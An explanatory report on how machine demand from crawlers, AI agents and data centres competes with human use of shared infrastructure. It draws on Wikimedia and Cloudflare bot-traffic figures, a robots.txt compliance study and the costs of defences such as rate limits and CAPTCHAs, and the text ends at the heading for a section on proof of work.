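# Shared public infrastructure and the shift from human use to machine use

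## What does it mean for shared infrastructure to move from human use to machine use?

Shared infrastructure consists of systems that many people and firms use at once, such as roads, electricity grids, water mains, the radio spectrum, and the servers and networks that carry websites. Governments and companies built most of these for people. Roads carried drivers, power lines supplied homes and workplaces, and people read web pages. Automated systems now use them as well. Crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, add to the load on the servers that human readers use. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run online services and artificial intelligence (AI), draw on the same power stations as households and sometimes on the same reservoirs. Driverless taxis compete with delivery vans for kerb space, and meters and sensors transmit on frequencies that other radio users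 might want.

"Machine use" means all demand from automated systems, whoever ultimately benefits. Its growth doesn't necessarily take anything away from people, because the shared system may also grow, or automated systems may use it at hours when nobody else did. The narrower term "reallocation" means a change that gives one group of users more of a shared system while leaving another group with less, or with access that is more expensive, later or less certain.

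### Capacity, peaks and congestion

Capacity is the most a system can deliver at one moment, measured in megawatts for a grid or requests per second for a server. Demand rises and falls through the day and the year while capacity mostly stays the same, so shortages come when demand peaks. A grid may run at half its capacity on a mild spring night and have nothing to spare on the hottest afternoon in July. A new customer who draws 10 megawatts around the clock causes no trouble on that night but adds 10 megawatts to the July peak, while one who can switch off for the afternoon adds nothing to it.

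Economists call a good rival when one person's use leaves less for others. An apple is rival and an idea is not. Most infrastructure falls in between, and *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management* (Frischmann, 2005) uses the highway to explain how. Late at night, an extra car doesn't slow other drivers. Past a certain number of cars, the road becomes congested, and each additional car slows everyone by more than the last. When the traffic clears, the road is as good as it was before.

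Frischmann called such resources "partially (non)rival". In *Commons and Growth* (2013), a review of Frischmann's later book, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler found the term confusing and preferred to call them non-scarce over much of their use. Under either term, whether one user leaves less for another depends as much on the time of use as on the system.

Frischmann also imagined a highway that would flow freely at rush hour if large trucks kept off it. Banning the trucks spares all the other drivers but puts the whole burden on truckers. Letting everyone in spreads the burden across all drivers. Building enough lanes removes the jam, but someone has to pay for them. The disputes over data centres and crawlers largely involve the same choices.

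### Hardin's pasture

*The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), makes the best-known argument about overuse. It describes a pasture open to everyone, on which each herdsman decides whether to add one more animal. The owner keeps all the proceeds of selling the animal, a gain of nearly 1, but bears only a fraction of the damage from the extra grazing because all the herdsmen share it. With ten herdsmen, his net gain is about 0.9. Every herdsman has the same reason to keep adding animals, and eventually the grass is gone. Even an animal that did 5 units of damage would benefit its owner, who would bear only half a unit.

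The same calculation applies fairly directly to the web. A company that runs a crawler keeps the value of the pages it collects, while the website's owner, and sometimes its other visitors, bear the burden of serving them. Galilee, Papper and Galloni wrote in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that much of the traffic from well-behaved bots goes to fetching pages that have not changed since the last visit, amounting to billions of requests. These fetches give the crawler's operator no new content, whereas Hardin's herdsman gained something from each animal he added. The three write for Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites.

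Hardin saw two remedies, government regulation and private property. His main concern was population, and he wanted compulsory limits on births, but most economists who later cited the essay left that part out. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, found two mistakes in the pasture story. Hardin confused the resource (a field) with the way people govern it (no rules at all). He also confused open access, where nobody may keep anyone out, with a commons, where a community sets the terms of sharing and can exclude outsiders. Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel Prize in economics largely for showing that communities often manage commons well. Hardin partly conceded the point in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), where he wrote that his most serious mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged".

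A shared system tends to be overused if it has limited capacity and no rule for what happens when that capacity is reached. Overuse is in some ways a less serious problem for infrastructure than for Hardin's pasture, because a server or a power line is fully available again as soon as demand drops, and its owner can usually enlarge it. Groundwater is more like the pasture, since an overpumped aquifer may take years to refill.

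The pasture story also assumes that all users are alike. Standard models of traffic do the same, and economists call the result anonymous crowding because it makes no difference whose car is the extra one. Frischmann and colleagues described what changes when sheep, donkeys and buffalo share the field, eat at different rates and get in each other's way. Whoever runs the field then has the option of treating some uses differently from others. Human and machine use of a website or a grid seems similar, though the operator often cannot tell which users are machines.

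### Why so much infrastructure is open to any use

Frischmann defines infrastructure by three criteria. Many people can use the resource at once, at least up to a point. Most of its value comes from what people use it to do. They can use it for a wide range of purposes, including some that markets don't price. A road, for example, is valuable mainly because it lets people trade, get to work and visit family.

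Frischmann used this to argue for open access, meaning access for everyone in a community regardless of who they are or what they want the resource for. Nobody can predict which uses will prove valuable, so an operator that picks among them will probably pick badly, and will favour uses that bring in money over those that benefit the public at large. Open access still allows charges, such as road tolls and postage, and some distinctions between users, as when telephone companies long charged businesses and households differently. Benkler added that open systems like these, among which he included roads, electricity, water and the Internet, mostly ration by queue and seldom by fine adjustments of price.

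This principle helps explain how machine use could grow so much with so little public decision-making. Under a rule of serving everyone, crawlers are admitted as readily as human readers. Giving people priority would therefore depart from how these systems have usually worked, and it needs a justification. The case for openness is strongest while there is spare capacity. Frischmann accepted that, where uses compete, it may be better to restrict some of them before congestion begins.

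### Four ways a share can move

A hypothetical system, such as a server, a substation or a pumping station, can deliver 100 units at any moment. People use 70 units at the busiest hour and 30 in the middle of the night, and pay $1 a unit. Machines then add a steady demand for 20 units, which raises use at the busiest hour to 90. Machines now account for 22 per cent of use at that hour, but people still don't have to wait or pay more.

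If machine demand then grows to 60 units, total demand at night is 90 units, which is still within the system's capacity of 100. At the busiest hour, total demand is 130 units, which exceeds it.

An operator may be unable to tell machine requests from human ones, and machines can then crowd people out. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a service that can handle 100 requests a second receives 200. Dropping requests at random may be unfair, but it is the only choice without other information. In the invented system, random refusals leave people with about 54 units and machines with 46. Suppose the machine users' software then starts sending every request twice to improve its odds. The system now receives 190 requests for 100 places, and people get about 37 of them.

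The operator can instead raise the price until demand fits capacity. Suppose every extra 10 cents cuts people's demand by 5 units but machine demand by only 1, because the firms behind the machines earn a good deal from each unit. At $1.50, total demand is back to 100 units, with people using 45 and machines 55. The operator has refused nobody, but people now pay $67.50 for 45 units, where they used to pay $70 for 70. The result depends heavily on which group is more sensitive to price. If the two sensitivities were swapped, people would keep 65 units.

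**A new priority rule.** A priority rule sets the order in which an operator serves users, or cuts them off, when capacity runs short. Suppose 100 units are available and people need 70. If people come first, they get all 70 and machines get 30. With the same equipment and demand, people get only 40 if machine users hold contracts that guarantee them 60. The rule has no effect in most hours of the year, so a household can lose its priority long before it finds out during a shortage.

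**Rebuilding.** The operator can convert part of the system into a form that only machines can use, as a city might by reserving a lane for driverless vehicles. If it converts 40 of the 100 units, people have 60 left, and 10 units of their demand go unmet at the busiest hour, even if half the machine capacity is idle. But rebuilding can also help everyone. If machines need only half as much capacity for the same job on equipment designed for them, 30 converted units meet all 60 units of machine demand, and the remaining 70 are enough for people. Galilee and colleagues want to rebuild the web this way, replacing designed pages with stripped-down text so that software agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) use less bandwidth. Whether people benefit depends on whether anyone still maintains the pages designed for them.

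### Testing a claim of reallocation

For each of these systems, the question is whether human users ended up with less, or with a more expensive, later or less certain share, or whether the system grew to serve both people and machines. Even if it grew, people may pay more. Suppose an operator supplies 100 units at $1 each, of which people use 70, and then adds 30 units that cost $3 each to supply. If the total cost is spread over all 130 units, the average is about $1.46, and people pay about $102 for the 70 units that used to cost them $70. If machine users cover the cost of the new units, people's bills don't change.

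| What the operator does at the busiest hour | Units for people | Units for machines | Price people pay | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests at random | 54 | 46 | $1.00 | Less |
| Raises the price until demand fits | 45 | 55 | $1.50 | Less, and dearer |
| Serves people first | 70 | 30 | $1.00 | None |
| Serves guaranteed machine contracts first | 40 | 60 | $1.00 | Less |
| Converts 40 units for machines only | 60 | 40 | $1.00 | Less |
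| Builds 30 units and spreads the cost | 70 | 60 | $1.46 | Dearer |
| Builds 30 units at machine users' expense | 70 | 60 | $1.00 | None |

Machines have 46 per cent of the system in three of these rows. In the first, people have lost nearly a quarter of what they had, in the second they pay 50 per cent more, and in the third they are unaffected. The machine share on its own is therefore weak evidence of reallocation. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that more than half of Internet traffic is now non-human, but that figure does not show whether any reader waited longer for a page.

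The test also needs a point of comparison, which is often the hard part. Prices and queues change for reasons unrelated to machines, so the fair comparison is with what people would have had without the machine users. Interested parties will estimate that differently. Averages can also mislead, since a small rise in everyone's bill and a large rise for a few poor households may look the same in the total. If people's share has become less certain, the record will show it only when there is a shortage.

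### The objection that machines act for people

A fundamental objection to distinguishing human use from machine use is that machines always act on behalf of people or firms. Behind each crawler, data centre and driverless taxi is somebody who wants an answer, a film or a ride, and a firm that hopes to profit from supplying it. On this view, people and firms are competing with each other for the same infrastructure rather than with machines, and some of them use more automation than others.

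Cloudflare argued that on the web "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." It saw no meaningful difference between an AI assistant that books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them by hand. In its view, a site owner needs to know whether traffic is an attack, or whether a crawler's load is in proportion to the visitors it sends back. Galilee and colleagues wrote that each agent has "a paying human on the other end", so a shop that blocks the agent blocks a customer. Lee noted in *The age of agents*, another Cloudflare post, that individual users, and not only bot owners, now direct bots.

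Cloudflare sells tools to websites that want to admit agents, so its argument should be read with some care. Perplexity, an AI search company, had an even more obvious interest when Cloudflare accused it of hiding its crawling. According to PC Gamer, Perplexity replied that Cloudflare was in effect treating any automated tool that serves users as suspect. But the argument does not depend on who makes it, and it is older than these disputes. In 2009, Reschke wrote to the group that maintains the web's basic protocol, proposing a note to clarify that a "user agent" could be a program with no person operating it.

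The distinction between human and machine use is still somewhat useful, even though the objection to it has merit. A household that loses 16 units to a data centre may get some of the benefit back through the services the data centre runs, and a ban on all machine use would harm blind readers who rely on software to read pages aloud.

The shift from human to machine use mostly concerns volume. A person reads one page at a time and has to sleep, so the number of people and the hours in their day limit human demand. Automated tools remove that limit, since one person can use them to generate thousands of requests a minute. Timing also differs. A crawler can usually come back at three in the morning, and some computing can wait or move to another region, but a family cannot put off heating the house until spring. Operators therefore have a reason to ask flexible users to give way first, and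 that reason would apply equally to flexible human users.

The people who benefit from machine use may not be the ones who bear its burdens. A data centre's users may live on another continent, while its neighbours share its substation. On the web, an agent does not look at the advertisements that pay for many sites. A machine acting for someone may be fetching a page for one person's private summary or to train a model for a million users, and Cloudflare pointed out that a site owner cannot tell which.

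The shift to machine use also raises the question of whose interests should come first. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the Internet's technical standards. Nottingham's *RFC 8890* (2020), which the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) issued as its consensus, argued that IETF decisions should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. An IAB draft defined end users as human users, including a person who connects through a browser "or another agent". APNIC's *RFC 8890* (2020), a blog post on the document, described them as "actual people". RFC 8890 is only advisory, but its reasoning seems a good way to keep the distinction between human and machine use. On this reasoning, an agent has no claim of its own, only its user's. "Machine use" then works as a rough marker for demand that is large, often flexible, and liable to benefit people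 other than those who bear its cost. The case for ranking a particular machine use below human use is weak when it has none of those features.

### Who runs each system

Frischmann observed that government still provides, coordinates or regulates most traditional infrastructure, even where private firms own it. The mix of public and private roles varies a good deal.

On the web, the choice of whom to admit is almost entirely private. A site's owner makes it, usually with help from a hosting company, which supplies the servers, and often from a content delivery network, which keeps copies of pages near readers and filters incoming traffic. Cloudflare is one of the largest of these networks, so its default settings can have nearly the effect of regulation.

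Electricity has the most layers of operators and regulators. In the United States, a local utility owns the wires and sends the bill. Across much of the country, a regional grid operator balances supply and demand; the largest, PJM, covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. State commissions approve the retail rates that homes and businesses pay. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, in which generators sell to companies that resell the power. A data centre typically buys retail power under state rules, but its demand also affects wholesale prices and loads transmission lines that FERC regulates. Texas is a partial exception because most of the state has a separate grid largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

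Water is governed more locally. Most Americans get theirs from a utility owned by a city or special district, and state law governs who may draw from a river or aquifer. State commissions regulate the prices private water companies charge, much as they do for electric utilities. Many utilities of both kinds have a legal duty to serve the customers in their area, which limits their freedom to choose whom they serve.

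States, counties and cities own most American roads. A city usually controls its kerbs and pavements, but in many places the state decides whether driverless taxis may operate there, and federal regulators set the vehicles' safety standards.

Public bodies allocate radio spectrum openly and in advance. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission licenses private and local-government users, while the National Telecommunications and Information Administration manages the frequencies that federal agencies use. Ofcom is the regulator in Britain, and countries coordinate their allocations through an international treaty. When a regulator reassigns a band, it normally issues a dated public order, whereas website operators don't have to tell anyone when they start turning some visitors away.

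## How much of the web's traffic and cost now comes from machines?

Website operators don't have to publish who visits them, so most public information about machine use of the web comes from the few organisations that release their own counts. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, attributed about 35 per cent of its page views in 2025 to bots, which are programs, such as crawlers, that send requests automatically. Cloudflare put the bot share of page requests on its network at 57.5 per cent in June 2026. These figures cover different sites and dates, and they also count different things. Another Wikimedia measure gives 65 per cent. Much of the difference depends on what a server has to do when somebody opens a page.

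### What it takes to serve a page

When a person clicks a link, the browser looks up the numerical address of the website's server, opens a connection and sends a short request that names the page. The request also carries a line of text, the user agent, that identifies the software. The server returns an HTML file, which holds the page's text and structure. The browser finds references in the file to images, style sheets and JavaScript programs, requests each separately, runs the programs and draws the page. A simple crawler fetches only the HTML, copies out the text, lists the links and requests those next.

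How much work a page request gives the server depends on whether a finished copy of the page already exists. Wikipedia's editors write in a markup called wikitext, which Wikimedia's software has to turn into HTML. To avoid repeating that for every reader, Wikimedia caches recently requested pages, storing finished copies close to the people likely to want them. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, by Petrillo and Müller, described a network of two main data centres and five caching centres that serves about 25 billion page views a month. A request goes first to a nearby centre. If that centre has no copy, the request goes on to a main data centre, which looks up the page and sends it back. The nearby centre then keeps a copy for the next reader.

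Suppose 1,000 people open the article on last night's football final. The first request goes to a main data centre, and a cache serves the other 999. Then a crawler requests 1,000 articles that nobody has opened this month, and every request goes to the main data centre. Each case counts as 1,000 page views, but the crawler causes 1,000 times as much work there. Real traffic is less extreme, because people also read obscure articles and crawlers also fetch popular ones.

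Wikimedia staff thought caching everything would probably be too expensive, though nobody had an exact figure, according to notes from a developers' meeting in *Responsible Use of Infrastructure* (2025) on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker. The raw wikitext is only about 500 gigabytes, they said, but rendering makes it bigger and editors keep changing it. Every old version of an article and every small variation in a web address also adds another item to store.

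### What Wikimedia measured

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, by three Wikimedia employees (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images, video and other multimedia had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. It attributed most of the rise to programs that copy openly licensed images from Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million media files, to train AI models. Later accounts, including Petrillo and Müller's slides, tend to omit that the 50 per cent figure covers only multimedia.

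Staff found the 65 per cent figure almost by accident. While moving some systems, they noticed that only a fraction of the requests reaching the main data centres came from clients that ran JavaScript, as ordinary browsers do. When they looked closer, they found that bots made at least 65 per cent of these expensive requests, which the cache couldn't answer. A JavaScript test catches simple crawlers but misses bots that run a full browser, so the true share could be higher. The test can also count people who have switched JavaScript off as bots, but few people do that.

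Together with the 35 per cent of page views, this gives a rough idea of how much likelier a bot's request is to be expensive. Take 100 requests, 35 from bots and 65 from people, and suppose that 10 of them miss the cache. Bots account for 6.5 of those 10 and people for 3.5. So about 19 per cent of bot requests are expensive (6.5 out of 35), against about 5 per cent of human ones (3.5 out of 65), and the ratio is about 3.4. The choice of 10 makes no difference, because it cancels out:

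(0.65 ÷ 35) ÷ (0.35 ÷ 65) ≈ 3.4

This ratio is only approximate, because the 65 per cent covers all of Wikimedia's systems, including its bug tracker and code-review site, while the 35 per cent covers only page views. The ratio also depends on how well Wikimedia identified the bots among its page views. If bots actually made 45 per cent of them, it would drop to about 2.3.

The one well-described case of readers getting worse service came when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. His English Wikipedia page drew more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the system could handle. But quite a few people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. A few of Wikimedia's connections to the Internet were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users until engineers rerouted the traffic.

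People caused that surge, but Mueller and colleagues argued that crawlers had used up the spare capacity needed to absorb it. As a hypothetical example, a connection that can carry 250 units and normally carries 100 can just absorb a surge of 150. If crawlers have raised normal traffic to 150, the same surge brings the total to 300 and the connection jams. Rerouting cleared the congestion, so the network as a whole evidently still had room. Readers' access had become less reliable, and was slower for an hour, but their share of capacity had not permanently shrunk.

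The more lasting cost is probably staff time. Wikimedia has around 40 site reliability engineers to keep its servers running, and the meeting notes compare their work against crawlers to a game of whac-a-mole. Under its 2026–27 plan, Wikimedia aims to halve the time they spend on scrapers (crawlers that copy content in bulk) and to reserve some capacity for serving popular media to people, according to *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026). Individual donors largely pay for this work, since they supply almost all of Wikimedia's revenue, according to *Wikipedia at 25* by Henner (2026), a former chair of its board.

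Wikimedia may have caused some of the load itself. When *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, reprinted the employees' post, a member of its team who signs as HaeB objected in the comments that Wikimedia offers bulk downloads of its text but had offered none of the Commons media files for over a decade. Anyone who wanted the whole collection had to fetch it file by file. Wikimedia Finland did this for a legitimate project and expected a second copy to take three months. Mueller replied that crawlers also take material that is available in bulk, because their operators want one tool that works on every site. That is a fair reason to doubt that bulk downloads would end the problem, but it is less convincing for media files, where the 50 per cent rise occurred and no bulk download existed.

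Newer figures put the bot share of page views at about the same level. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* reports more than 88 billion non-human views of Wikipedia in 2025. Henner reports about 177 billion views across Wikimedia's sites that year, excluding known bots. Together these figures imply that bots made a third of all views, and perhaps somewhat more, since Henner's count includes sites other than Wikipedia. In March 2026 Wikimedia's page *MediaWiki Product Insights/Responsible Reuse* still gave the figures of 35 and 65 per cent. Around 2019, an engineer on Wikimedia Phabricator put the recorded bot share at about 20 per cent and the true share 5 to 8 points higher. The bot share of page views has therefore risen from about a quarter to about a third over six years or so, a much smaller rise than that in media downloads.

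### Why Cloudflare's figure is higher

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bots had overtaken people online. He had first expected this at the end of 2027, then in early 2027, and he attributed the speed of the change to AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* put bots at 57.5 per cent of traffic and people at 42.5 per cent. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) put the bot share at around 56 per cent, down from a high of 62 per cent within the previous week.

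The 57.5 per cent figure covers only HTML requests (Hello Partner, *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO*, 2026) on Cloudflare's network, which sits in front of about a fifth of all websites (Rahimi, *Bots Surpass Human Internet Traffic for the First Time, Cloudflare CEO Says*, 2026). Leaving out images and scripts is reasonable, because otherwise one person opening one page would count dozens of times. But it also means the figure doesn't measure how much data bots use or how much work they create for servers.

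A hypothetical website shows how widely the answers can differ. It receives 100 page requests, 58 from bots and 42 from people. For each page a person requests, the browser also fetches 40 images, scripts and other files, bringing the total to 2 megabytes. The bots fetch only the HTML, at 0.1 megabytes a page. The cache fails to answer one in 20 of the people's page requests and one in five of the bots', a gap close to the one calculated for Wikimedia.

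| Measure | People | Bots | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page requests | 42 | 58 | 58% |
| All requests, with images and scripts | 1,722 | 58 | 3% |
| Data sent (megabytes) | 84 | 5.8 | 6% |
| Pages the site's own server has to supply | 2.1 | 11.6 | 85% |

The figures in the table would change with different kinds of bots. Crawlers that collect pictures and video sharply increase bots' share of data, as they did at Wikimedia, and an agent that uses a full browser loads everything a person's browser would. But no single percentage can represent the web's traffic, and the page-request figure, which gets most of the headlines, is neither the highest nor the lowest.

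Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's compilation of Cloudflare data, puts AI crawlers at 20.3 per cent of verified bot traffic in May 2026. Verified bots are those whose operators Cloudflare has confirmed, including search engines. They don't include agents that pass for ordinary browsers, so the figure isn't enough to determine whether Prince was right about agents. Hello Partner listed the automated share of traffic as 92.8 per cent in Gibraltar, 76.3 per cent in Singapore and 72.4 per cent in Ireland. These figures also need careful interpretation, because Singapore and Ireland host many data centres, and in a territory as small as Gibraltar a few busy servers can generate more traffic than the whole population.

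Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in a high figure, because it sells tools for blocking and charging bots, and its own software decides which requests count as automated. These are reasons for caution, but the figure is still worth using, since few other organisations see as much of the web. The figure may also be too low, because Cloudflare counts any bot it fails to recognise as human.

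### Smaller sites

In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, run by New York University's law school and the University of Exeter, sent a short questionnaire to mailing lists for people who manage the online collections of galleries, libraries, archives and museums. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports 43 responses from Europe, North America and Oceania. The respondents ranged from large national libraries to small community organisations, and 17 of them gave further interviews, live or by email. Of the 43, 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic, which 27 attributed to bots collecting AI training data. Another seven thought bots might be contributing.

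Bots tended to arrive in swarms for fairly brief periods, and many institutions learned of the growth in bot traffic only when it overwhelmed their servers and took their collections offline. Human visitors then had no access at all, a more serious loss than Wikipedia's slow hour. A librarians' discussion group had described the pattern in November 2024, reporting up to millions of requests a day and, in some cases, a single crawler using more than 200 Internet addresses. Such a swarm is hard to spot. If 200 addresses each request one page every ten seconds, none is faster than a person skimming, but together they request 20 pages a second, which would overload a server that can build only 10.

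Weinberg acknowledged a strong response bias, since institutions in trouble had more reason to answer, so 39 out of 43 is not an estimate for museums in general. The evidence for attributing the growth to AI is weaker still, because few respondents had tracked bots before the crisis, leaving most with no earlier data for comparison, and some dated the growth to 2021, before the current rush for training data. The survey does establish that the outages happened at a range of institutions, few of which expected them.

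Open-source software projects have had similar trouble. They often publish manuals, bug reports and the full history of their code, which gives crawlers an enormous number of rarely visited pages to fetch. On 17 April, in *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, Jonglez (2025) told the developers of OpenWrt, a free operating system for home routers, that their documentation site had been struggling for days. The requests came from a huge number of home Internet connections, mostly in Brazil. Their user agents looked legitimate at first sight but included Windows 98 and Internet Explorer 6, which hardly anyone still runs. Jonglez blamed AI companies and suspected that they were paying householders to relay the requests. That is plausible, but traffic relayed this way is hard to trace to a company.

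### Telling bots from people

The simplest clue that a visitor is a machine is the user agent, where well-behaved crawlers identify themselves. The sender writes that line, though, and Wikitech's *Bot traffic*, Wikimedia's guide for bot operators, warns that malicious operators have copied the names of known crawlers. Large companies therefore publish the addresses their crawlers use, so that websites can check whether a name is genuine. Neither method catches a bot posing as a person, so sites have to go by behaviour, such as how many pages a visitor opens and how quickly.

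In May 2025, Wikimedia mistakenly counted large numbers of bot requests as human page views. Its count of human page views from Brazil reached 1.5 billion, up from 275 million a year earlier, and it recorded 300 million separate devices in a country of little more than 200 million people. Analysts traced the error to a filter that classified any visitor with fewer than 10 page views as human before applying its other tests (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics*, 2025). The bots' requests came from many addresses under many browser identities, so most of the apparent visitors stayed below 10 views. Some requested pages at a rate of more than 30 a minute, which would have failed another test, but the filter never applied that test to them.

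Analysts eventually identified the bots by their habit of following every link. Wikipedia articles link to comparisons between their successive versions, which ordinary readers seldom open but crawlers request along with everything else. The analysts collected the addresses from which several apparent visitors had opened comparisons for the same article within a short time, and reclassified the traffic from those addresses as automated. At the peak on 25 May, this removed about 85 per cent of the supposedly human views and left something close to the normal level. This is consistent with the yearly comparison, where getting from 1.5 billion back to 275 million means removing 82 per cent. On 12 April, a normal day, the same method removed 3 to 4 per cent. Those views could have come from bots that the old filter had missed or from real readers who shared an address with a bot, and engineers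 spent some weeks trying to reduce the number of real readers misclassified in this way.

heise online's *Wikipedia* reported that Wikimedia recounted its traffic from March to August and reclassified much of the rise in May and June as bot traffic. Before the recount, human page views worldwide had seemed to be up 9 per cent on the year. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views were down roughly 8 per cent on the same months of 2024. The two percentages may not cover identical periods.

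The 8 per cent fall in human page views is poor evidence that machines are crowding people out. The Foundation attributed it to generative AI and to search engines that summarise answers on the results page, so people no longer need to visit. Henner doubts that AI is the main cause, because Wikimedia's page views had dropped 9 per cent since 2016 while the number of Internet users grew by 83 per cent. In both explanations readers chose to go elsewhere, and nobody blamed slow pages. The fall still raises the bots' share of page views. If 65 of every 100 views are human and 35 come from bots, an 8 per cent fall in human views lifts the bot share to about 37 per cent, even if bot requests stay the same.

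The corrected filter worked for only a few months. In November 2025 apparently human views from Vietnam rose by about 260 per cent, and those from Hong Kong and the Philippines more than doubled. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Inflated user traffic since November 2025* (2025) traces most of the Vietnamese traffic sampled on the busiest day to one Internet provider already known to engineers as a source of residential proxies. These are household devices that relay strangers' requests, often because the owner installed an app containing the relay code. The requests appear to come from an ordinary home connection. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dr Strangebot* (2026) lists a Wikimedia engineer's talk on why a smart plug might be using 30 gigabytes of traffic.

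The count for Vietnam was still too high in January 2026. Published numbers of human readers are therefore best taken as upper limits. The errors matter most for small sites, where a modest number of bots can outnumber human readers. On many of the smaller Wikipedias, articles about places suddenly filled the lists of most-read pages. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025*, a volunteer from the Afrikaans edition complained that the edition's statistics had become unreliable, and later wrote that the January figures were even worse.

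## How do websites keep room for human readers, and what does that cost them?

A website owner can ask crawlers to keep away, or can make their requests slower, harder or more expensive. Most measures that stop machines also hinder some people, because a server often can't tell the two apart.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

The oldest defence, introduced in 1994, is a plain text file called robots.txt, which human readers don't notice. The owner puts it at the top level of the site and lists the pages that each named crawler should leave alone. Many owners also ask for a pause between requests, although this "crawl delay" isn't part of the official standard. A compliant crawler reads the file first and follows it, but nothing on the server enforces it.

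In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of compliance on a busy Duke University website, changing its robots.txt every two weeks. The original file restricted almost nothing. The next asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, another allowed most bots into only one part of the site, and the last barred most bots from everything except robots.txt. For each file, they calculated a compliance ratio between 0 and 1. Under the full ban, for example, it was the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt.

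Average compliance was 0.62 for the crawl delay, 0.31 for the partial ban and 0.26 for the full ban, so bots complied less as the rules got stricter. The crawl-delay figure overstates how much bots obeyed the rule, because many already crawled that slowly and a bot that visited only once counted as compliant.

Compliance varied widely between bots. GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic, both scored 1.0 under the full ban. Bytespider scored 0.03, but its operator, ByteDance, had not promised to respect the file. Applebot scored 0.04 even though Apple had made that promise, and its score matters more because it accounted for nearly 16 per cent of the traffic across the 36 sites in the wider dataset. Crawlers that obeyed the ban didn't always follow the milder requests, with ClaudeBot scoring 0.48 on the crawl delay and GPTBot 0.31 on the partial ban. This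 is unhelpful for a site owner who would admit crawlers if they came more slowly.

Of the 47 bots in the full-ban experiment, 15 never fetched robots.txt, so they never read the new rules. Fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week.

Other evidence on whether bots obey robots.txt is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a smaller study in which all six AI bots that had promised to respect the file did so, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarizes earlier research as finding that the major AI crawlers generally comply. But the museums and libraries that answered Weinberg's survey found the file ineffective against the swarms of bots that overwhelmed them. These findings can both be true. The Duke ratios cover only bots that identified themselves, and the operator of a scraper that poses as an ordinary browser has no reputation to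 protect. Headless Chrome, a browser that runs without a screen and is popular with scrapers, scored 0.01. At Wikimedia, Petrillo and Müller reported that some crawlers followed links the site had explicitly excluded and evaded its rate limits. They added that big companies don't always know what their own crawlers do, and that several teams may collect the same data.

The Duke data come from early 2025, and newer work has looked more at the instructions site owners write for crawlers than at what crawlers do. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), for instance, examines the instructions startups give AI crawlers. Writing these instructions takes work, because the owner has to know each crawler's name and new crawlers keep appearing.

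The file also keeps out only the crawlers that obey it, including web archives and careful academic projects, while the worst-behaved crawlers continue. Duke's web team avoided some of this by exempting eight bots, including an archiving crawler, from the stricter rules.

### Rate limits and blocked addresses

A rate limit caps the number of requests that one Internet address can make in a given time. Once an address passes the cap, the server returns errors until the period ends. This works well against a single fast crawler but badly when the crawling is spread across many addresses. To hold the 200 addresses in the earlier example to the 10 pages a second that the server can build, the owner would have to cap each address at three pages a minute, and the crawlers could still use all of the server's capacity. The cap would also block readers, since someone looking for one photograph in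 an online collection easily opens more than three pages a minute.

A university or mobile network may also put hundreds of users behind one IP address, so a per-address request limit set with one person in mind is too low for a reading room full of people.

Many of Weinberg's respondents went further and blocked visitors by address, country, domain or user agent. Some of these blocks seemed to work, but few respondents expected that to last. Kim and colleagues point out that many bots use virtual private networks (VPNs), which pass traffic through somebody else's address, so a blocked bot can return from a new one. People who use VPNs for privacy share those addresses, so they lose access too. Country blocks are even less precise. Blocking Brazil would have relieved OpenWrt's documentation site last year, but it would also have shut out every Brazilian who needed the documentation.

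Logins would separate people from bots more reliably, at least for a while. Weinberg's respondents were reluctant to use them, partly because they doubted the effect would last and because a login defeats the purpose of putting a collection online. They also worried about escalating costs. Weinberg notes that research on online behaviour also suffers when it uses the same techniques as the scrapers, though at a much smaller scale.

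### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA gives visitors a task meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photographs that contain a bus. Kim and colleagues write that CAPTCHAs used to deter bots effectively, but that they add a lot of friction for people and recent AI can solve them easily. Cloudflare estimated in 2021 that a CAPTCHA took the average person 32 seconds. The company was promoting a replacement at the time, but the figure seems plausible.

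Picture puzzles are harder on blind readers, who rely on software that reads a page aloud. A description that let this software explain the picture would also give bots the answer. Many sites offer a sound recording instead, but that doesn't help someone who is also deaf. As AI improves, designers can make the puzzles harder, but that mostly excludes more people.

### Proof of work

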